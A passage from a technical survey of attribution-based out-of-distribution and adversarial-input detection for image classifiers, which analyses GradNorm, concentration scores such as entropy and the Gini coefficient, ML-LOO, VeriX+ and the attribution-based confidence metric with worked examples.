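IG_j = w_cj × h_j

The predicted class also depends only on the features, so anyone who has the features and the last layer's weights can calculate every attribution. The attributions therefore add no information, and they can lose some. For example, with weights (2, −1, 0), features of (3, 1, 2) and (3, 1, 50) both give attributions of (6, −1, 0) if the predicted class is the same.

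For some detectors, even the weighting makes no difference. Among inputs with the same predicted class, each attribution is a feature multiplied by a fixed weight. If no weight is zero and the detector uses a separate covariance matrix fitted to each predicted class, the Mahalanobis distance to the class mean is the same for attributions as for features, because the matrix corrects for the scaling. This distance changes if all classes share one covariance matrix, because each class scales the features differently. KNN distances also change, because features with large weights count for more.

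Reweighting features can greatly affect OOD detection. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished a given OOD dataset from in-distribution data, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But they needed OOD examples to find these directions, and the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others. The weights w_cj reflect what separates the known classes from each other, which may have little to do with what separates them from OOD inputs.

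The same argument applies to earlier hidden layers. Attributions for the units of a layer depend only on that layer's activations and the rest of the network. If attributions from a middle layer outperform features from the last layer, the improvement may come from the choice of layer. A fair comparison also includes a detector that uses the middle layer's activations directly.

### The input layer: the same feature from different components

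Suppose a network has four input components and a single feature, F = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4. With a zero baseline, each component's attribution equals its value. The inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) therefore have different attributions, but both have a feature value of 4, so any score computed from the feature is the same for both, whether it uses confidence, energy or distance.

Their attributions differ in how widely they are spread. *TriGuard* (2025) measures this by entropy:

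H = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i = |a_i| / Σ_j |a_j|

For (4, 0, 0, 0), one component has the whole sum and the entropy is 0. For (1, 1, 1, 1), each component has a quarter of the sum and the entropy is log 4, or about 1.386. If ID inputs usually spread the sum evenly, a detector can flag the first input by its attributions but not by its feature.

A density model of the raw input would also tell these two inputs apart, since the attributions here are the input. Attributions have an advantage when the network ignores many components. Suppose the network also receives 1,000 components that it doesn't use. Among ID inputs, all components vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the four used components have a mean of 1. On these four, the squared distance of (4, 0, 0, 0) from the mean is 12, while the ID average is 4 with a standard deviation of 2.8, so the input stands out. On all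 1,004 components, the excess is still about 8, but the standard deviation is 45, so the anomaly is too small to detect. Attributions remove this noise because they are zero for the unused components, but for the same reason they miss any anomaly that affects only those components.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example for whole datasets. The model is f = x1 + x2. In the training data, x1 lies between 0 and 1 and x2 between 1 and 2, and in the new data the two ranges are swapped. The distribution of predictions stays the same, but the distribution of attributions changes. By completeness, if two individual inputs have different predictions, at least one of their attributions must differ too.

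In another experiment, attributions made information more usable. Two components, each with a standard normal distribution, were uncorrelated in the old data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. The target was their product plus a little noise. With 50,000 samples from each dataset, tests on the components one at a time found no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60). The same tests on each component's Shapley values, an attribution method that also satisfies completeness, gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. However, calculating the correlation directly would also have revealed the change, because 0.2 is about 45 standard errors at that sample size. The experiment also pooled thousands of inputs, whereas an OOD detector has to judge each input alone.

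However, modelling the raw input is not a reliable alternative. Li and colleagues imagine ID inputs distributed normally around 0 and OOD inputs around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model centred on 0 fits the ID data perfectly, but it flags an input at −2 as readily as one at 2. A model centred far below 0 fits the ID data very badly but ranks the two groups as well as possible. A good fit to ID data therefore doesn't guarantee good detection, whether the density model uses raw inputs or attributions.

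### The logit inside the attributions

With a fixed baseline, the attributions for a logit sum to that logit minus a constant. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) observes that the largest logit tends to be higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. A detector that uses unnormalised attributions may therefore succeed only because it has recovered the logit.

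Suppose an ID input has attributions (6, 3, 1) and an OOD input has (3, 1.5, 0.5). The sum, the largest value and the Euclidean length all separate the two, and a density model fitted to the raw vectors might too. But both vectors have 60%, 30% and 10% of their total on the three components, so they differ only in scale, and the logit would have separated the inputs without any attributions.

The simplest remedy is to divide each attribution by the sum of the absolute values, as the entropy formula does. This loses nothing if the detector also receives the logit separately. But normalising may not remove the confound completely, because the pattern of attributions can also vary with the logit. An ID input with a partly hidden object might have both a low logit and widely scattered attributions. A stricter check is to compare ID and OOD inputs with nearly equal logits and see whether the attribution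 score still separates them.

### GradNorm and the case against gradients

GradNorm is the most direct evidence that a gradient-based detector may use only information already in the features and confidence. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) proposed the method. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D to measure how far the softmax output is from a uniform distribution over the K classes, then takes the gradient of D with respect to the last layer's weights and sums the absolute values of its entries. In-distribution inputs tend to have larger gradients.

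Huang and colleagues themselves show that the score splits into two factors. The derivative of D with respect to logit k is p_k − 1/K, and the derivative of logit k with respect to its weight on feature j is h_j. The chain rule multiplies the two, so

GradNorm = Σ_j Σ_k |h_j (p_k − 1/K)| = (Σ_j |h_j|) × (Σ_k |p_k − 1/K|)

The first factor is the size of the features, and the second is how far the probabilities are from uniform. With features (3, 1) and probabilities (0.9, 0.1), the factors are 4 and 0.8, and the score is 3.2. Both factors come from the forward pass, so computing the score doesn't require gradients.

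The product was much better than either factor on an ImageNet classifier and four OOD datasets:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the features | 71.00% | 74.65% |
| Distance of the probabilities from uniform | 73.18% | 81.66% |
| GradNorm (the product) | 54.70% | 86.31% |
| Energy | 71.03% | 82.74% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that gradients are informative because they combine the features with the output. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) conclude from the same formula that gradients are unnecessary, because if combining the features and output helps, a detector can do so directly. They also designed a second gradient score, ExGrad, and showed that it is also the product of two factors, the size of the features and Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k).

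They tested these scores on small image datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10), using each in turn as ID data and the other two as OOD data. For ImageNet, they used the same four OOD datasets as Huang and colleagues. The table gives average AUROC.

| Score | Small datasets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the probabilities from uniform | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| Size of the features × energy | 89.6% | 87.9% |
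| GradNorm | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| ExGrad | 92.5% | 69.4% |

The best score in each setting used no gradients, but it was a different score in each. On the small datasets, GradNorm's second factor alone beat every gradient score. It led the best of them, a version of ExGrad that uses the weights of all layers, by only 0.9 points, but was ahead in five of the six pairs of datasets. On ImageNet, the size of the features multiplied by energy beat GradNorm on all four OOD datasets. Igoe and colleagues raised the average for this product to 91.7% by changing how they measured the size of the features, but they chose that measure using the test data.

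They also tested a common explanation of why gradients work, which is that a network would need large changes to learn an unfamiliar input. If so, gradients from the whole network should detect unfamiliar inputs better than gradients from the last layer. To test this, they built a score called BatchGrad, which adds one training example from each class to the loss. Its average AUROC was 78.7% with gradients from all layers and 92.5% with the last layer alone. Almost all of this gap comes from the CIFAR-10 classifier, where the all-layer version was at chance. The two versions were almost equal on the other two classifiers, so the result doesn't show that gradients from earlier layers are generally worse.

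Igoe and colleagues conclude that whatever existing methods had extracted from gradients was easier to obtain in another way, but they don't claim that gradients are useless.

### How far the objection reaches

GradNorm takes gradients with respect to weights, whereas attribution methods take them with respect to input components or hidden units. The objection still applies to attributions at the last hidden layer, because the features completely determine them, but it does not apply to attributions at the input. For example, in a network with the single feature h = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), the inputs (4, −1) and (2, 2) both give h = 4, so their features and confidence are identical. The gradients of h with respect to the input are nevertheless different, (1, 0) and (1, 1), because the second ReLU is inactive for the first input.

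| Quantity | What determines it, given the network |
|---|---|
| GradNorm at the last layer | Last-layer features |
| Attributions at the last hidden layer | Last-layer features |
| Attributions at an earlier hidden layer | Activations of that layer |
| Attributions at the input | The input |

The experiments on earlier layers give some evidence about attribution gradients. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for a weight is the incoming activation times the attribution gradient of the unit the weight feeds. The sum of absolute weight gradients is therefore the size of the incoming activations times the size of the attribution gradients. Huang and colleagues computed GradNorm at several depths and found an FPR95 of 73.52% in the first block and 65.07% in the fourth, against 54.70% at the last layer. This suggests that the size of internal gradients is a poor score on its own. However,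 the factorisation isn't exact in convolutional layers, where one weight acts at many positions, and summing absolute values discards any pattern across the units. *GradPCA* (2025) accordingly distinguishes GradNorm from GAIA, a detector based on disruptions in attribution maps.

### Different attributions, identical predictions

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) raises a different problem. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding an arbitrary function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient.

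Suppose a two-class network has logits x1 and 0, and a second network adds 5·x2 to both. The two networks give the same class probabilities for every input. For the input (1, 1), both give the first class a probability of 73%. With a zero baseline, the IG attributions for that class's logit are (1, 0) in the first network and (1, 5) in the second, and their entropies are 0 and 0.45. A detector based on logit attributions could therefore flag an input in one network and accept it in the other.

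Attributing the log-probability avoids this, because g cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret show that these gradients are still vulnerable to a tiny but very rapid ripple. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(10,000·x1) to the loss changes it by at most 0.001, but can change its gradient by 10. A detector that uses the gradient at a single point has no protection against this ripple. Exact IG is much less sensitive to it, because averaging along the path cancels the ripple and the attribution of x1 moves by at most 0.002.

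Logit gradients in ordinary networks are nevertheless far from arbitrary. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret propose reading exp(z_c(x)) as an unnormalised probability density for inputs of class c. The gradient of the logit is then the gradient of the log-density, and shows which small changes would make the input more typical of the class. Under this interpretation, adding g(x) to every logit changes which inputs count as typical but not the predictions. It also changes the energy score by exactly g(x). The part of the logits that softmax discards may therefore be what an OOD detector needs.

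Their experiments support a link between this implicit density and the quality of explanations. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, some with a penalty that brings the implicit density closer to the true one. The penalized networks' gradients were better at identifying unimportant pixels. But the network trained without a penalty had a poor implicit density, higher for noisy images than for real ones. A post-hoc detector can't add the penalty because it has to work with the classifier as it is. The penalty that targets the density directly also cut accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

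Gradients of ordinary networks can also highlight the wrong pixels. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images from two blocks stacked in random order, one with a handwritten digit and one with a meaningless square pattern. Only the digit determined the class, yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. The gradients of networks trained to resist adversarial changes highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues attribute the error to leakage between examples, in which the gradients highlight places where the digit appears in other images. Such a pattern could still be regular enough among ID inputs for a detector to notice a departure from it, but an alarm would then be weak evidence that the classifier had relied on the wrong part of the image.

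## Scoring how concentrated or dispersed the attributions are

One way to turn an attribution map into a single score is to measure how much of the total attribution is concentrated in a few components rather than spread across many.

### Five scores

Like entropy, most concentration scores start from each component's share of the total attribution:

p_i = |a_i| / Σ_j |a_j|

The shares of the N components add up to one.

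- **Entropy**, −Σ p_i log p_i, runs from 0 to log N and is highest when all shares are equal.
- **Participation ratio** is 1 / Σ p_i². It runs from 1 to N and roughly counts the components that matter.
- **Gini coefficient**, which economists use for inequality of wealth, is Σ (2i − N − 1) p_(i) / N, with the shares sorted from smallest to largest. It is 0 for equal shares and approaches 1 when one of many components holds everything.
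- **Top-k share** is the part of the total held by the largest k percent of components.
- **Interquartile range (IQR)** is the 75th percentile of the values minus the 25th. It usually applies to the raw attributions, with their signs, and not to the shares.

If a map has four components with shares of 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, the squared shares add up to 0.535, so the participation ratio is 1/0.535 = 1.87.

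| Score | Shares 0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05 | Four equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.87 | 1.39 |
| Participation ratio | 1.87 | 4 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.525 | 0 |
| Share of the top 25% | 70% | 25% |
| IQR of the shares | 0.275 | 0 |

The IQR measures how much the values differ, not how many components share the total. It is zero when all components are equal, but also when only one component out of a hundred is nonzero, because the 25th and 75th percentiles are then both zero.

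The other scores can also disagree. The shares (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) are more concentrated than (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) according to entropy (0.69 against 0.94) and the Gini coefficient (0.50 against 0.45). They are less concentrated according to the participation ratio (2.00 against 1.92) and the share of the largest component (50% against 70%). The participation ratio depends mostly on the largest shares, while entropy is more sensitive to small ones.

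Myana and colleagues found such disagreements on real maps. Of six attribution methods, IDGI had the highest Gini coefficient on five of six networks, but their own method, ERIG, had the lowest entropy on all six. IDGI's maps have a few extreme values over a busy background, whereas ERIG's have a quiet background and no extreme values. They computed entropy on maps converted to 256 grey levels and the Gini coefficient on a different rendering, which may explain some of the disagreement. A detector should therefore compute its scores from the raw attributions.

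### What the scores leave out

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, compared fifteen concentration scores. They took it as given that such a score depends only on the sizes of the values, not on their signs or order. For a detector, both omissions matter:

- **Sign.** The attributions (7, 2, 0.5, 0.5) and (7, −2, 0.5, −0.5) have the same entropy, although two components in the second map count against the class.
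- **Position.** A map concentrated on a bird's beak can have the same score as one concentrated on a few noisy pixels in the sky. A concentration score might therefore catch an aircraft whose attributions scatter across the sky, but miss one whose attributions form a tight cluster in the wrong place.

Scores based on shares also discard the total size of the attributions, which is often an advantage because it stops the score from simply recovering the logit. The IQR of raw attributions still depends on their size, so multiplying every attribution by 100 also multiplies the IQR by 100.

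### Image size and object size

Hurley and Rickard list six properties that a concentration score should have, and two of them show how image size and background affect a detector. "Cloning" means that the score stays the same when every component is repeated, as happens when a program enlarges a picture by copying pixels. "Babies" means that concentration rises when zero-valued components are added, as happens when a picture gains an empty border. The table applies both changes to the four-component example.

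| Change | Entropy | Participation ratio | Gini coefficient | Share of the top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 1.87 | 0.525 | 70% |
| Each component becomes two equal halves | 1.56 | 3.74 | 0.525 | 70% |
| Four components with zero attribution join | 0.87 | 1.87 | 0.76 | 90% |

Entropy and the participation ratio change with resolution but not with empty background, while the Gini coefficient changes with empty background but not with resolution. No score fully avoids the problem. Hurley and Rickard prove that a score must change when zeros are added if it is unaffected by cloning and total size and always falls when some of a large component's value moves to a smaller one. Of the fifteen scores, only the Gini coefficient had all six properties. Dividing entropy by log N puts it between 0 and 1 but makes it change in both cases. Splitting each value into halves raises it from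 0.63 to 0.75, and adding the zeros instead lowers it to 0.42.

Object size affects concentration scores even when every image is resized to the same dimensions. Suppose a bird covers 2% of one ID photograph and 40% of another, and the attributions are spread evenly over the bird in both. The participation ratio is then 20 times as large in the close-up, and the entropy is higher by log 20, or about 3. If an OOD dataset contains more close-ups than the training data, a concentration score could separate the two datasets by framing alone.

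Averaging an attribution map over blocks of pixels before scoring it reduces the influence of single noisy pixels, but makes the score depend on the block size. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports that this averaging changed the concentration of the maps more for adversarially robust versions of the image model CLIP than for the standard version.

### Entropy compared across networks

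*TriGuard* shows how strongly IG entropy depends on the dataset by reporting it for five networks on each of three datasets. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equal components that would have the same entropy.

| Dataset | Image size | Entropy | Equivalent number of equal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28 × 28, grey | 4.2–5.1 | 66–169 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 28 × 28, grey | 5.0–6.2 | 150–469 |
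| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 32 × 32, colour | 7.3–7.4 | 1,440–1,640 |

CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many values as the others, which accounts for part of the gap. The two greyscale datasets have the same image size, so their difference must have another cause, probably that clothing fills more of the frame than thin pen strokes do.

*TriGuard* uses entropy to compare networks and does not test whether it can detect untrustworthy individual inputs. Across the fifteen combinations of network and dataset, entropy correlated at −0.45 with "adversarial error", which would mean that networks with more dispersed attributions resist attacks better. But the error figures are doubtful. One CIFAR-10 network classifies only 57.4% of clean images correctly, yet its adversarial error is 0%. The paper's list of measurements includes accuracy under attack instead of adversarial error. If the reported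 figures are accuracies, the correlation means that networks with more dispersed attributions resist attacks less well. The correlation also pools three datasets with very different typical entropies.

Retraining a network can change the entropy by as much as the difference a detector might look for. *TriGuard* added a training penalty meant to concentrate the gradients of the loss. On a small MNIST network, the IG entropy rose from 4.47 without the penalty to 5.29 with the strongest one. On a ResNet101, also with MNIST, it fell from 5.02 to 4.19 with a penalty. A threshold set for one network therefore does not carry over to a retrained version.

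### ML-LOO: the range of leave-one-out attributions

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, did test individual inputs, though only adversarial ones. They used leave-one-out attributions, which set one component to zero and record how much the probability of the predicted class falls:

a_i = p(x) − p(x with component i set to 0)

On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, attributions were more dispersed for adversarial images than for natural ones. The standard deviation, the median absolute deviation and the interquartile range (IQR) all showed the difference, and the IQR separated the two groups slightly better than the other two measures. The simplest version of the detector flags an image when its IQR is high.

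This version worked poorly on adversarial images that the network classifies with high confidence, so Yang and colleagues extended it to hidden units. They recorded how much each unit's activation changes when one input component is set to zero, and computed the IQR of those changes for each unit. All of these values come from the same forward passes. A logistic regression then combines the IQRs into one score.

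The regression needs examples of attacks, so for each attack Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 adversarial images and the 1,000 natural images they came from, then tested it on the same number of new ones. They compared it with Mahalanobis distance and with LID, which uses distances to neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the activations locally occupy. The table gives AUROC on the CIFAR-10 ResNet for two attacks. FGSM changes every pixel in a single step. C&W searches for a very small change that flips the decision, and has a setting for how confident the classifier should be in the wrong answer.

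| Training attack | Test attack | ML-LOO | Mahalanobis | LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | C&W | 99.5% | 96.2% | 99.0% |
| FGSM | FGSM | 99.7% | 77.0% | 97.2% |
| C&W | FGSM | 79.6% | 73.0% | 61.0% |
| C&W, mixed confidence | C&W, mixed confidence | 84.0% | 64.0% | 64.9% |
| C&W, mixed confidence | C&W, low confidence | 71.1% | 64.1% | 44.5% |
| C&W, mixed confidence | C&W, high confidence | 98.8% | 96.6% | 81.6% |

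ML-LOO has the highest AUROC in every row, but its near-perfect results depend on training it on the same attack it is tested on. With a threshold that rejects 5% of natural images, it caught 99% of FGSM images after training on FGSM but only 14% after training on C&W. AUROC does not reflect much of this drop. After training on C&W, the detector still had an AUROC of at least 98% on three of the five other attacks.

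The low figure for low-confidence attacks is surprising, because the simple IQR works best on these images. This may be because a logistic regression gives each unit's IQR a fixed positive or negative weight, so a wide range can't count as a sign of an attack when the wrong answer is uncertain and as a sign of a normal image when the wrong answer is confident.

The simple IQR may also mostly measure confidence. Leave-one-out attributions are changes in a probability, so like IG attributions for a probability, they shrink as the probability approaches 1. If each pixel affects only the predicted class's logit, the same small logit changes give an IQR about 24 times as large at a confidence of 0.6 as at 0.99, even though each pixel's share of the total attribution is the same. This would explain why the simple IQR misses high-confidence attacks. Yang and colleagues did not include MSP in the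 comparison, so their results do not show how much the attributions add beyond confidence alone.

The IQR of IG attributions also detected adversarial images in tests on three attacks, but less well than the IQR of leave-one-out attributions or the detectors that use several layers. But IG needs much less computation on large images. Leave-one-out needs one forward pass per component, or about 50,000 passes for a 224 × 224 image even if each pass masks all three colour values of a pixel together.

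### VeriX+: the size of a guaranteed explanation

Another way to measure dispersion is to count the pixels that must stay fixed to guarantee the prediction. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, a system that finds a set of pixels such that, if they keep their values, changing the others by up to ε provably cannot alter the predicted class. VeriX+ goes through the pixels in order of sensitivity and uses a verification program to check whether each one, or a whole batch, can vary within this limit. The pixels that must stay fixed form the explanation. Removing any one of them would break the guarantee, although a different set might be smaller.

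A large explanation counts as suspicious. To test this on OOD inputs, Wu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and gave it 300 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic sign dataset GTSRB. They converted the colour images to greyscale and cropped them to the size of the digit images. Explanation size separated digits from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 93% and from traffic signs with 98%, beating MSP on both. These are easy far-OOD tests, because photographs and traffic signs look nothing like white digits on black.

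Wu and colleagues also compared average explanation sizes between natural and adversarial images, and between right and wrong answers, on a fully connected MNIST network. They excluded images for which all 784 pixels could vary.

| Images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, correctly classified | 177 | 128 |
| Natural, misclassified | 399 | 311 |
| Adversarial, correctly classified | 466 | 299 |
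| Adversarial, misclassified | 562 | 536 |

Misclassified images had larger explanations than correctly classified ones in every comparison. But the ordinary network's explanations were larger for adversarial images it classified correctly than for natural images it misclassified, so explanation size reflects more than whether the answer is wrong.

The gap between the scores of the top two classes also affects the size of the explanation. Suppose an image has four equally important pixels, and varying any one of them can shrink this gap by at most 0.5. If the gap is 1.6, three pixels can vary freely, and the explanation contains one pixel. If the gap is 0.6, only one pixel can vary freely, and the explanation contains three. The pixels are equally important in both cases, so the larger explanation comes entirely from the narrower gap, which also lowers confidence.

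Wu and colleagues found explanation size competitive with MSP for detecting misclassified images, using 500 correctly classified and 500 misclassified images from each of MNIST and GTSRB. A nearest-neighbour classifier that used both scores identified wrong answers with 82% accuracy on MNIST and 73% on GTSRB. They do not report the accuracy of a classifier that used MSP alone, so the added value of explanation size is unknown.

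Explanations with this guarantee are also slow to compute. The convolutional MNIST network has only four channels per layer and 20 hidden units, yet an explanation took 42 seconds on average. On a similarly small network for traffic signs, it took about four minutes.

### Are wrong answers concentrated or dispersed?

These results suggest that untrustworthy inputs have dispersed attributions, but Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) argue the opposite in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They propose that adversarial images cause wrong answers through a relatively small number of pixels with high attributions. When they blacked out the 0.4% of pixels with the highest IG attributions, the label changed for 33% of natural ImageNet images and for 71% to 97% of adversarial ones, depending on the attack.

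*GAIA* (2023) is on the side of dispersion. It counts non-zero attribution gradients in hidden layers and finds more of them for OOD images.

| Source | Untrustworthy inputs | Measurement | Result for untrustworthy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Adversarial | Label changes after masking the top IG pixels | More label changes |
| Yang and colleagues | Adversarial | IQR of leave-one-out attributions | Wider range |
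| Wu and colleagues | OOD, misclassified, adversarial | Pixels in a guaranteed explanation | More pixels |
| *GAIA* | OOD | Non-zero gradients in hidden layers | Fewer zeros |

**The type of anomaly** explains part of the disagreement. Jha and colleagues saw the strongest effect for adversarial patches, which are visible stickers that make the network output a label such as "banana". Masking 0.4% of the pixels changed the label for 98% to almost 100% of these images. Most of the highest attributions lay inside the patch, so the concentration here is real and results from the attack itself. But Jha and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both tested FGSM, C&W and other attacks that spread small changes over the image, and they still described the results in opposite terms.

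The attribution method does not seem to be the main reason either. Jha and colleagues used IG and Yang and colleagues used leave-one-out, but Yang and colleagues also detected adversarial images using the IQR of IG attributions.

**The layer** can't explain the difference between those two papers, because both attribute the answer to input pixels, but it does matter for *GAIA*. On ImageNet, its count of non-zero gradients had an AUROC of 49.6% (chance) in the first block of the network and 86.9% in the last. *GAIA* also reports that average gradients differ between ID and OOD images, and that the direction of this difference reverses between the inner layers and the final feature map, so a direction found in one layer may be wrong in another.

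The four papers probably disagree mainly because they measured different things. Suppose a natural image has attributions (0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) and an adversarial one has (0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05). The adversarial image's IQR is 18 times as large, so its attributions have a wider range. Its entropy is lower, at 0.87 against 1.28, so they are also more concentrated. Similarly, the shares (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) contain no zeros but are far more concentrated than (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which contains two.

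The masking and explanation-size results are also compatible. If an image lies close to a decision boundary, removing a few pixels can change the answer, and guaranteeing the answer requires holding many pixels fixed. Both measurements may therefore detect a fragile answer, however concentrated or dispersed its attributions are. The ImageNet results of Jha and colleagues fit this explanation. Masking changed the label most often for C&W and DeepFool (97% and 95%), two attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and less often for FGSM and its multi-step version, PGD (71% to 76%). Their MNIST results do not fit, because masking changed fewer labels for C&W and DeepFool (53% and 67%) than for FGSM and PGD (72% and 68%).

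None of the four papers computed a share-based score, such as entropy or the Gini coefficient, for individual inputs and measured how well it separated trustworthy from untrustworthy ones. It is still unclear whether a high or a low score should flag an input as untrustworthy, and the answer may differ between kinds of input.

### An alarm for both directions

The builder should therefore use a two-sided alarm, which flags inputs whose attributions are either unusually concentrated or unusually dispersed. To accept 95% of ID inputs, the builder computes the scores on ID validation data and sets thresholds that reject the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. Setting the thresholds separately for each predicted class removes some of the effect of object size, since whales usually fill more of a photograph than wasps.

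The two-sided alarm loses some accuracy when all the OOD inputs lie on one side. Suppose the entropy of ID inputs follows a normal distribution, and the entropy of OOD inputs has the same spread but a mean two standard deviations higher.

| Alarm | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| High entropy only | 36% | 92% |
| Low entropy only | nearly 100% | 8% |
| Both directions | 48% | 86% |

If the OOD mean were two standard deviations below the in-distribution mean instead of above it, the first two rows would swap and the third would stay the same. The two-sided alarm wrongly accepts 12 percentage points more OOD inputs than the best one-sided alarm, but a one-sided alarm set in the wrong direction accepts almost all of them.

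Reversing a score with an AUROC of 8% raises the AUROC to 92%. But anyone who reverses it after seeing the test results has used the OOD test data to design the detector, so the 92% may not hold for other OOD inputs. A one-sided alarm is justified if separate validation examples of the expected anomaly, such as adversarial patches, consistently lie on one side.

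## Masking the most important input components and watching the answer

A detector can also use attributions to choose a few input components to remove, and flag the input if removing them changes the classifier's answer. One research group published two versions of this idea in 2019. The simpler version blacks out the pixels with the highest attributions. The other makes many randomly altered copies of the input and counts how many the classifier still assigns to the original class.

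### Blacking out the top pixels

Jha and colleagues compute IG for the predicted class with a black baseline and rank the pixels with positive attributions. They black out a small share of the top-ranked pixels and increase that share step by step until the class changes. An input is more suspicious if a smaller share is enough to change the class.

An input should count as robust only if no combination of its top pixels changes the answer when masked. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 pixels already have about a million. Jha and colleagues instead rely on a theorem that if masking some of the top pixels changes the answer, masking all of them does too. The theorem assumes that masking a pixel with a positive attribution never helps the predicted class, whichever other pixels are masked. IG does not guarantee this. Suppose class A has the logit 1 + (x1 + x2)/2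 − 1.5(x1 − x2)² and class B always has 0.5. For the input (1, 1), A's logit is 2, so the classifier answers A, and x1 and x2 each have an attribution of 0.5. Masking x1 alone lowers A's logit to 0, which changes the answer to B, but masking both lowers it only to 1, so the answer is still A.

The method worked best on adversarial patches. Jha and colleagues added patches to 1,000 ImageNet images and kept the cases where the Inception-v3 classifier gave the label the attacker wanted. They then masked 0.4% of the pixels.

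| Patch | Successful attacks | Label changed after masking | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 347 | 99.71% | 1 |
| Toaster | 376 | 98.14% | 7 |
| Baseball | 747 | 99.20% | 6 |

Smaller patches were easier to detect. This helps the defender, since an attacker usually prefers a small patch because it fits on more surfaces.

However, the same mask changes the label of a third of clean images, so if one image in a thousand contains a patch, the detector raises about 330 false alarms for every patch it finds. Masking only 0.1% of the pixels still changes the label of 18% of clean images. Accepting 95% of them would require an even smaller mask, which would probably miss more attacks. On MNIST, masking the top 10% of attributions changes the label of 6% of clean digits. Masking the top 20%, which caught 53% to 72% of adversarial digits, changes the label of 19%.

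Some of the false alarms may come from the masking itself, because a photograph with black specks is an unfamiliar input. The builder can check this by blacking out the same number of randomly chosen pixels. If that changes nearly as many labels, the attributions contribute little.

### The attribution-based confidence metric

*Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) replaces the single mask with random sampling. For a baseline of zero, the attribution-based confidence (ABC) of an input takes four steps:

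1. Find the predicted class and compute the attribution A_j of every component x_j for that class.
2. Assign each component the probability P_j = |A_j/x_j| / Σ_k |A_k/x_k|.
3. Make S copies of the input, setting component j to its baseline value with probability P_j.
4. Classify the copies. ABC is the share of them that keep the original class.

The calculation needs no training data and no validation data, although a builder still needs ID data to choose a threshold.

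Suppose a classifier has three input components. Its logit for class A is 3·x1 + x2 + x3, and its logit for class B is always 2. The inputs (1, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5, 1) both give class A a logit of 4, so the classifier is 88% confident in both cases. The attributions are (3, 0.5, 0.5) for the first input and (1.5, 1.5, 1) for the second. Dividing each attribution by its component's value gives (3, 1, 1) for both inputs, so the probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20%. The table shows what happens when each copy changes one component.

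| Component set to zero | Probability | A's logit, input (1, 0.5, 0.5) | A's logit, input (0.5, 1.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 60% | 1 (answer changes to B) | 2.5 |
| x2 | 20% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| x3 | 20% | 3.5 | 3 |
| **ABC** | | **0.4** | **1** |

ABC separates two inputs that MSP cannot distinguish, because the classifier's answer on the first depends on a single component. But ABC also depends on confidence. If class B's logit were 0.5, the classifier would be 97% confident in its answer on the first input, and that input's ABC would rise to 1.

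The probabilities add up to one, so each copy changes about one component on average. In a photograph with 150,528 values, changing a single value seldom affects the answer. For large images, a builder may have to scale up the probabilities or mask whole blocks of pixels, and either choice changes the score.

The number of copies also affects the precision of the estimate. With 100 copies and a true ABC of 0.85, the standard error is about 0.036, so many inputs fall on one side of a threshold or the other by chance. A sequential test proposed in slides on the paper by Jha and colleagues stops as soon as the result is clear enough. After each copy, the program updates the ratio of the probability of the results so far under a high value of ABC to their probability under a low one. If these values are 0.9 and 0.8 and the builder tolerates a 5% chance of error in each direction, the test stops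 after the first 25 copies if all keep the class, or after the first five if all change it. Inputs with an ABC between the two values take longest.

### The theorem behind the sampling probabilities

Jha and colleagues justify the ratio A_j/x_j with a theorem. They argue that it approximates the sensitivity of the output to x_j, meaning the gradient at the input. With a baseline of zero, dividing the IG formula by x_j gives

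A_j/x_j = ∫₀¹ ∂F(αx)/∂x_j dα

which is the average gradient along the path. The theorem therefore amounts to a claim that the average gradient is close to the gradient at the end of the path.

The proof starts from completeness. If the input changes slightly, the change in the output equals the change in the sum of the attributions. Jha and colleagues then assume that a change in x_j affects only its own attribution, which makes the sensitivity ∂A_j/∂x_j. Differentiating the IG formula gives

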